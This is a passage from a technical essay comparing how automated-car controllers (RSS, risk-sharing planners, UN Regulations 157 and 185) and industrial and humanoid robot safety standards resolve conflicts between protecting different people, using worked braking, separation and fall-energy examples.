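The argument for prioritising the gap ahead is also stronger than "own safety" suggests, because the gap also protects the driver of the stopped car, who has done nothing to the automated car and cannot get out of its way. If the obstacle were an empty car, only the safety of the automated car's passenger would justify the priority.

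In the motorcyclist's case, the stopping-distance rule that Yu and colleagues used in most of their simulations requires a gap of about 49 m. The car has 38 m, so the filter brakes at its simulated limit of 7 m/s², and the rider hits the car at close to 7 m/s. The soft constraint for the rider does not change this. If the filter gave first priority to avoiding a crash ahead, second to the rider and third to spare headway, it would brake at about 5.3 m/s² instead.

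### The driver behind owes the distance

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) starts from the fact that no car can guarantee that others won't hit it. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, for example, may have no way to escape. The researchers, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, therefore aim for a car that never causes a crash. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas.

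Responsibility-Sensitive Safety has five rules. A car must not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly, or take right of way that others haven't given it. It must be careful where visibility is poor, and it must avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another.

The rule about hitting from behind sets a minimum distance. Let v_r and v_f be the speeds of the rear and front cars. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond, and in that time it may accelerate at up to a. It then brakes at b_min or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than b_max. The safe distance is

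$$d = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

or zero if the result is negative. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes. The third is its stopping distance, and the last is the front car's.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, a is 2 m/s² and b_max is 8 m/s². An automated car that responds in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² needs a gap of 10 + 0.25 + 36.75 − 25 = 22 m. A human driver who takes 1 second and brakes at only 4 m/s² needs 56.5 m, or about 2.8 seconds of headway. Many drivers follow more closely than that, so under the formula with these settings, they would be in the wrong much of the time.

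Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, because they determine what each driver may assume about the others. *Learning Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts from Demonstrations* (Leung, Veer and colleagues, 2022) proposes learning such assumptions from recorded driving. In a test on motorway traffic where cars weave across each other's paths, the resulting safety measure was less cautious than common alternatives. But the method learns from collision-free driving and assumes that reasonable drivers don't put themselves where a crash is unavoidable, an assumption that a tailgating motorcyclist may break.

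Under RSS, a car must brake when it is too close to the one ahead, and when several such duties apply, it obeys the strictest. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered also asking the front car to speed up a little when another approaches fast from behind. They rejected the idea because the front car might also have to brake for a vehicle ahead of it, and the two duties would contradict each other. RSS therefore keeps its rules consistent by giving the rear car no right to extra room.

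While the follower is too close, the front car still has a duty not to brake harder than b_max. Since b_max is greater than b_min, this limit never conflicts with the front car's duty to brake for the car ahead of it. If everyone follows the rules, nobody crashes. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) supports this with a proof for cars following one another, checked by theorem-proving software.

In the motorcyclist's case, the automated car needs a 47 m gap to the stationary car ahead but has only 38 m. It must brake at between 6 and 8 m/s², and the rider hits it at between 5.1 and 8.5 m/s. Braking at 5.3 m/s² would stop the car in time but break the rules. The rule about avoiding crashes helps only a little. When another driver fails to respond properly, the car must take evasive action if it can, for example by moving over, but it must still brake at least as hard for the car ahead.

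The extra braking does protect against error. If the stopped car is actually 37 m away, an automated car braking at 5.3 m/s² hits it at 2.8 m/s. Braking at 5.5 m/s² would stop the automated car in time, but the rider would hit it at about 3.8 m/s. A regulator could allow this by setting b_min at 5 m/s² instead of 6, but that would also lengthen the required gap.

### Sharing the risk

A planner can compare the risks to each person instead of relying on who is responsible for keeping a safe distance. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, calculate a risk for every road user under each path the car might take. The risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. The planner keeps the highest risk to each person along each path.

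The harm depends on how much a collision would change the person's speed. For vehicles A and B travelling in the same direction, the change for A is

$$\Delta v_A = \frac{m_B}{m_A + m_B}\,|v_A - v_B|$$

where m is mass. A formula fitted to US crash records converts this into a probability of serious injury, with separate versions for people inside vehicles and for unprotected people such as pedestrians and cyclists. It ignores age, gender and damage to property.

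The planner then scores each path on the average risk, the average difference in risk between any two people, and the worst harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely. When calculating the average risk, it gives less weight to road users who are responsible for the danger, such as a driver who runs into the car ahead, but their weight never falls to zero.

Here are some invented risks for three of the braking levels, in per cent:

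| Braking | Passenger | Driver ahead | Motorcyclist | Average risk | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 m/s² | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.17 | 0.33 |
| 5.3 m/s² | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| 7 m/s² | 0.1 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 2.03 | 4.00 |

The average alone favours 5.3 m/s². With equal weights, though, the average and the difference add up to 1.50 for 4.8 m/s² and 2.00 for 5.3 m/s², so the planner would choose 4.8 m/s² and drive into the stopped car. That choice cuts the rider's risk by half a percentage point but raises the other two people's risks by 0.8 points each. The risks become more equal mainly because two people are worse off. The worst-harm score also favours 4.8 m/s² if the rider's injury is the worst in both cases.

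The discount for responsibility would not change this result, because it applies only to average risk. Even if it removed almost all of the rider's risk from the average, equal weights would still favour hitting the stopped car. Giving most of the weight to average risk would avoid this result. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the final weights to public debate and further research.

The planner averages the risks by dividing by the number of people, but the published formula for the discount omits that division. Taken literally, with three people and a discount of more than a third, a path would score better if it raised the rider's risk. This is presumably a slip, because Geisslinger and colleagues state that the planner should never try to raise a responsible person's risk without benefit.

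Geisslinger and colleagues tested the ethical planner, with equal weights, in 2,000 recorded and hand-made traffic scenarios against a "selfish" version that minimised only the automated car's own risk. When they compared the 100 highest risks in each group, the risks to the automated car were about the same under both planners. Other road users had lower risks with the ethical planner, especially pedestrians and cyclists. In the collisions that occurred, however, total harm to people outside the car was similar for the two planners. They attribute the discrepancy to errors in the risk model and to the small number of collisions.

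None of this tests the dispute about followers. The simulated traffic, including any follower, kept to its path whatever the automated car did, so the researchers switched off the discount for responsibility. The simulations therefore could not show how the planner treats an attentive driver compared with a careless one.

### Keeping risk away from vulnerable people

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, objects to judging automated cars only by total harm. In a 2025 interview with Autonomous Vehicle International, he imagines a technology that halves road deaths but kills far more pedestrians than human drivers do. He expects people to reject it and argues they would be right to look beyond the total. He also points to Cruise, a robotaxi company that had to stop operating after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, even though Cruise claimed its data showed a large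 overall safety benefit.

Koopman wants companies to meet several requirements before they optimise anything. Total risk must be acceptably low, and so must the risk shifted onto vulnerable groups. He also wants limits on negligent driving by the computer and on specific dangerous behaviour, and requirements for ethics and fairness. Doing well on one requirement cannot make up for failing another.

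These requirements apply to a fleet over many miles, so they don't determine how hard a car should brake in a single emergency. They can still be used to judge a policy, but the result depends on what the policy is compared with. If a human were driving instead, took a second to react and then braked at 8 m/s², the car would hit the stopped car at almost 11 m/s, and the motorcyclist would then hit the wreck at roughly 13 m/s. Every option in the first table is better for the rider than that. Even braking at 7 m/s² therefore shifts no risk onto the motorcyclist compared with human driving, though it more than doubles the speed of the impact compared with the same car braking at 5.3 m/s².

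Koopman's pedestrian example compares automated driving with human driving. That makes sense for deciding whether to allow automated cars on the road, but comparing what the car did with what it could have done is better for choosing between two versions of its software.

Two official ethics reports are also relevant. According to Geisslinger and colleagues, Germany's 2017 ethics code for automated driving supports balancing risks. In 2020, an expert group appointed by the European Commission treated unavoidable crashes as an extreme case of ordinary risk management. The group wants pedestrians and cyclists to have protection similar to that of other road users, and it also favours "creating a culture of responsibility". These last two aims conflict when a vulnerable road user, such as a motorcyclist, is tailgating.

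### Does a careless follower forfeit protection?

RSS requires little of a car to protect a tailgater beyond keeping its braking within a limit and taking any available evasive action. A risk-sharing planner gives the tailgater's risk less weight but still counts it. Koopman's worry about vulnerable groups applies regardless of who was at fault for each death.

Geisslinger and colleagues defend their discount partly as a way to discourage abuse. If pedestrians learn that automated cars always stop, some may step out in front of them. Drivers could similarly learn to tailgate automated cars to make them move aside, but only if the cars visibly give way to tailgaters. But a motorcyclist is unlikely to ride more carefully because of how the car ahead would brake in an unexpected emergency.

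Fault is also hard to judge from a single moment. The motorcyclist may have closed in over the last kilometre, or the automated car may have moved into the gap two seconds ago. RSS treats these cases differently. If the danger began when one car moved sideways into the other's path, the duty to respond concerns that sideways movement, so a driver isn't automatically to blame for being close behind. A controller that discounts the follower's safety would need to keep a record of how the gap became short. Even that record would leave out some of the reasons for people's actions. Geisslinger and colleagues, citing the philosopher Antti Kauppinen, distinguish a pedestrian who runs into the road carelessly from one who is running for their life.

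The conflict between the safety of occupants and outsiders depends on which vehicle is behind the car. Suppose the automated car weighs 1,800 kg, and a motorcycle and its rider weigh 280 kg together. By the formula above, an impact at 7 m/s changes the car's speed by only 0.9 m/s but the motorcycle's by 6.1 m/s. If a 30-tonne lorry hit the car at the same closing speed, the car's speed would change by 6.6 m/s. A car designed to protect only its passenger would therefore put a high priority on making room for a tailgating lorry and hardly any on making room for a motorcyclist. Geisslinger and colleagues cite research showing that passengers have an incentive to choose cars that protect them above all else, which gives manufacturers a reason to build them that way.

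A tailgater's fault seems a good reason not to spare them by driving into an innocent person. It is a much weaker reason to brake harder than the situation ahead requires, because that puts the rider at greater risk of being hit from behind to gain room that nobody needs. But when distances and road grip are uncertain, it is hard to tell how much of that room is unnecessary.

### What the UN rules require

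The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane without further input from the driver, at up to 130 km/h. These systems may operate only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The original version took effect in January 2021, according to the UN Treaty Collection's *United Nations Regulation No. 157*. The regulation applies in the countries that have adopted it, which do not include the United States.

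The central duty resembles RSS. The system must not cause any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision, and it must avoid a collision if it can do so safely without causing another. It must also anticipate trouble and keep its speed changes stable and gentle, which should help the drivers behind as well.

The motorcyclist's case just meets the regulation's definition of an imminent collision risk, which is a collision that braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot avoid. An emergency manoeuvre is then meant to avoid the collision or make it less severe. But every option here leads to a collision, so the duty to avoid one collision without causing another does not settle how hard to brake. Whether the automated car "causes" the impact from behind is again a question of fault.

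The regulation sets a minimum following distance and, for lane changes, defines an area in which another vehicle could matter. This area extends forward by the minimum following distance and backward by a critical distance, both of which change with the car's speed. The regulation therefore explicitly protects a driver approaching from behind in the next lane. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a running list of amendments, includes one from June 2025 that allows the system to make ordinary lane changes only on roads where it can assess and handle the speed of an approaching vehicle.

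On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted a broader regulation, the first international one for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The forum adopted it, as Regulation No. 185, alongside a parallel text for countries that certify vehicles differently. Regulation 157 took about seven months to go from adoption to entry into force. At the same pace, the new one would take effect in January 2027.

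The new rules rely less on fixed pass-or-fail tests and more on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring after the cars are in use, and a safety case, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough. This probably leaves manufacturers considerable freedom in how they divide limited space between two drivers, as long as they can defend the result to the approval authority.

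Guidance on how to interpret the rules could narrow that freedom. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes a draft meant to help manufacturers and authorities apply the requirements consistently. The drafters still expected to restructure and refine it before a meeting in mid-September 2026.

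## Does the same conflict arise where people work beside robots?

A factory robot arm can have a person on each side, and its controller can have a safety constraint for each person. Unlike a car on a motorway, the arm can usually resolve a conflict between these constraints by stopping, but not when stopping is dangerous.

The main rules are in ISO 10218, a two-part standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Part 1 covers the robot and Part 2 covers its installation in a workplace. In 2016, another specification, ISO/TS 15066, added limits for robots working close to people. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218 and finds that the new Part 2 makes most of that specification binding. The new Part 2 also drops the term "collaborative robot", because safety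 depends on the whole application, including the workpiece and whether the tool is, for example, a sponge or a knife.

ISO (2025) describes the older specification as a complement to the new Part 2, and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) still sells it with the 2025 editions in the *ISO/TS 15066 / ISO 10218-1 / ISO 10218-2* package.

### Keeping a distance or limiting the force

Speed and separation monitoring requires enough distance for the robot to stop before it reaches a person. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) lists the terms of this distance, which add up to

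$$S_p = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

Here v_h is the person's speed towards the robot and v_r is the robot's speed towards the person. The robot takes T_r to react and T_s to stop, and covers S_s while stopping. C allows for how far a hand can reach before the sensor detects it, and the two Z terms allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

Suppose a worker walks towards a robot at 1.6 m/s. The robot is moving at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops in another 0.3. The worker covers 0.64 m in those 0.4 seconds, and the robot covers 0.1 m while reacting and 0.15 m while stopping. With 0.2 m for the three margins together, the required distance is 1.09 m.

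In practice, the robot often slows down before it has to stop. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes workplaces where a laser scanner monitors two zones around the robot. The robot slows steadily as a person crosses the outer zone and stops when the person enters the inner one.

Power and force limiting allows a moving robot to touch a person, provided that the contact transfers too little energy to cause injury. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) explains that the permitted energy sets a maximum speed for the robot. For a permitted force F, a body part with stiffness k and mass m_h, and a robot with an effective mass m_r, the maximum speed is

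$$v_{\max} = \frac{F}{\sqrt{k}}\sqrt{\frac{1}{m_r} + \frac{1}{m_h}}$$

In an illustrative case, a robot with an effective mass of 5 kg hits a hand with a mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75 N/mm. If the permitted force is 280 N, the robot may move at up to 1.4 m/s. If a bench behind the hand stops it from recoiling, the hand acts as if it were far heavier, and the speed limit falls to about 0.46 m/s. Hartmann and colleagues note that the 2025 standard therefore distinguishes a brief knock (transient contact) from clamping (quasi-static contact).

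### A robot between two workers

If the robot is between two workers who stand 2 m apart, and either might walk towards it, the robot cannot keep 1.09 m from both while moving at 1 m/s. That would take 2.18 m.

A stricter reading of the formula counts the robot's travel only against the worker it is approaching. The other worker then needs 0.84 m, which reduces the total to 1.93 m. But that leaves only 7 cm for the arm, and most industrial arms are thicker. When an arm turns, its elbow may also move towards one worker while its gripper moves towards the other.

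However, the required distance shrinks as the robot slows down. An arm 20 cm thick, halfway between the workers, is 0.9 m from each. With the same reaction time, braking and margins, the formula allows the arm to move at 0.78 m/s. At 0.6 m the limit would be 0.38 m/s, and at 0.36 m the arm would have to stop.

Each worker's constraint sets a maximum speed for the robot, so with two workers nearby, obeying the lower maximum satisfies both constraints. Force limiting sets another maximum. The robot can satisfy all of these limits by stopping, whereas a car on the road also has a minimum speed because of the driver behind.

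An arm can also stop much faster than a car. This arm takes 0.3 seconds and 15 cm to stop once it reacts, while a car braking hard from 20 m/s takes almost 3 seconds. A worker who walks into the stopped arm may get a bruise, but a driver who runs into a stopped car at speed may be killed.

*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) puts the same requirement into a safety filter by writing it as a barrier function, using the shortest distance predicted between the person and the robot while the robot stops. The prediction assumes that the person's acceleration stays constant during the stop, so the margin C has to cover any sudden change in movement.

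### Moving away instead of stopping

A robot that stops whenever somebody comes close may get little work done in a busy workshop. Designers can make it move out of the way instead, but moving away from one person may bring it closer to another.

The controller in *Distributed Virtual Model Control* uses simulated springs and dampers to push a robot arm away from people's hands, and pushes harder when a hand approaches quickly. The designers tune the springs and dampers, so the controller is not learned. They tested different settings with participants who left the workspace and came back at least four times, in runs of more than a minute each, and measured the total time the arm spent closer to a person than the required distance. This total does not show whether the arm came too close to one hand because it was avoiding another.

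The result also depends on how fast the designers expect people to move. They assumed a hand speed of 0.8 m/s, because the workspace was small, and a robot speed of 0.3 m/s. With their other values, the required distance is about 0.35 m if the arm slows steadily. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports that ISO 13855, the standard for positioning protective sensors, assumes 2 m/s for a reaching hand and 1.6 m/s for a walking person. At a hand speed of 2 m/s, the required distance would be about 0.63 m, so an arm could meet the requirement calculated for 0.8 m/s and still be too close for a quick reach.

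### A trapped hand and a blocked exit

Gill-Lakhowal (2026) points out in *Physical AI Safety* that interrupting a robot's half-finished action may be dangerous. If a robot arm pins a worker's hand against a bench, then stops and locks its brakes, the hand stays trapped. The arm has to back away a few centimetres to free it, so this worker's safety requires movement. If a second worker is 30 cm behind the arm, the separation formula with the earlier values allows no movement in that direction, so the cap and the floor conflict as they did in the driving example.

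The conflict is easier to resolve with a robot arm because the arm can back away from a trapped hand at 5 cm/s, slowly enough for a light touch to be harmless. The designer can let the arm come close to the second worker and rely on force limits to protect them. A ranking of constraints, like the one Arnström and Garofalo used for a car, could put the force limits first, freeing the hand second and keeping the distance third. But the controller still has to detect that a hand is trapped and work out which way to move the arm, because moving it the wrong way could crush the hand further.

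Stopping can also block somebody's escape. Suppose a mobile robot 0.8 m wide stops in the middle of an aisle 1.4 m wide because people are nearby, leaving 0.3 m on each side. If a fire alarm sounds, the people trying to get past keep triggering the rule that makes the robot stop, so it stays in their way. Edging to one wall would leave a single gap of 0.6 m, but the robot would have to move among people to get there. It would be better to send the robot to a marked bay as soon as the alarm sounds, before the aisle fills up.

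Gill-Lakhowal advises defining such exits in advance, then withdrawing the robot's permission to act at random moments and comparing its behaviour with the plan. This test could reveal a robot that stops in a doorway, but it would need people in the aisle to reveal the conflict with the alarm. Some of this work falls to the company using the robot, which knows where its escape routes are. According to ANSI, the American standard for industrial mobile robots gained a third part in 2026 that sets out users' responsibilities in their own workplaces.

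### Cutting the power makes a walking robot fall

An emergency stop on a conventional machine often cuts the power, but a robot walking on two legs would then fall over. Ding and colleagues, who work at Siemens, explain that the robot's safe state is standing still and balanced, which requires power and a working controller. Michele Silva, a safety engineer quoted in Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*, warns that a humanoid without power "can fall over and crush you". Manufacturers told Mint that they knew of nobody seriously injured or killed by a humanoid.

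The robots are heavy enough for this to matter. Digit 5, a humanoid that Agility Robotics announced in September 2026, is 1.81 m tall and weighs 129 kg, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*. If its centre of mass is 0.9 m above the floor, a fall releases up to about 1,100 joules. The earlier example of a robot touching a hand allowed about half a joule. Only part of that energy would reach a person, but limiting the speed of the robot's arms would do little to make a fall safe.

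The closer a person is, the harder the robot must brake, but braking too hard can also topple it. If somebody steps out too close in front of it, the robot may be unable to stop in time without falling. This is more likely in the middle of a step, because the robot has to put its foot down in the right place before it can stand still.

Staying upright should probably come first in that case. A slow bump from a standing robot is likely to do less harm than its full weight landing on someone, and the robot could also hit a person on the other side as it fell.

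### Stopping a humanoid twelve times

Ding and colleagues tested a Unitree G1 humanoid robot as it carried a small cube between two workstations in a 3 m by 1.5 m space. A light curtain, which detects anything that crosses its beams, guarded the open side. If a person crossed it, a safety computer would signal the robot by radio to stop and stay balanced.

In the completed trials, the researchers interrupted the radio link in four ways, including switching off the access point and disconnecting its antenna, and tried each one three times. The robot came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds in all 12 trials. This is encouraging, but 12 trials are too few to show that falls are rare. If one stop in five ended in a fall, there would be about a 7% chance of seeing no falls in 12 trials.

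The time the robot takes to stop largely determines how far away people have to be. Ding and colleagues put the worst-case response to someone crossing the curtain at about 1.1 seconds, most of which is the robot's stopping movement. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers almost 1.8 m in that time, more than the shorter side of the robot's workspace. Their total appears to use the normal radio delay of up to 39 milliseconds, but the system tolerates up to 192 milliseconds before it treats the link as lost. A delay that long would bring the response time to nearly 1.3 seconds, and the person would cover about 2 m. The robot may also be walking towards the person, which adds to the distance.

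The G1 had to stop and stay balanced in these trials, but nobody was so close that it could not do both. Ding and colleagues left measuring stopping distances at different speeds to a later study. They also do not say whether the manufacturer's balancing controller was learned. So neither their trials nor the tests with springs and dampers show how a learned controller would divide the danger between two people.

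Machine learning may help prevent the conflict, as it did for a simulated car. Ding and colleagues describe a neural network, trained by Sun and colleagues, that predicts whether a humanoid robot can still stop safely and intervenes before the robot loses that ability. Its predictions are probabilities, so they can't give the guarantee that certification requires. A simpler precaution is to limit the robot's walking speed so that it can always recover its balance.

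Manufacturers are trying other designs. Digit 5 can stop or sit down when people come near, whereas earlier models had to work behind barriers, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Sitting lowers the robot's centre of mass, but it takes time and the robot has to stay balanced on the way down. Mint reports that Neura Robotics designed its 80 kg humanoid to collapse onto itself if it cannot recover its balance. Dexmate avoids the problem by putting its robots on wheeled bases with most of the weight near the floor.

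### A standard for robots that must balance

None of the existing standards fully covers these robots. In its 2025 proposal for a new standard, ISO explained that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of robots that move around. It also explained that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes machines that must actively balance. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant for industrial robots that could become unstable without power, whether they have legs or wheels.

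In June 2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft under consultation, so its requirements could still change. It applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict their access. A separate Part 2 will cover how companies install and use the robots, and many questions about escape routes and people on both sides would belong there.

ISO approved the project in May 2025, and more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it, according to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*. Publication is due around May 2028. Agility expects Digit 5 to be generally available by the end of 2027, so its first customers may have to decide before the standard is ready how close people can work to the robot.
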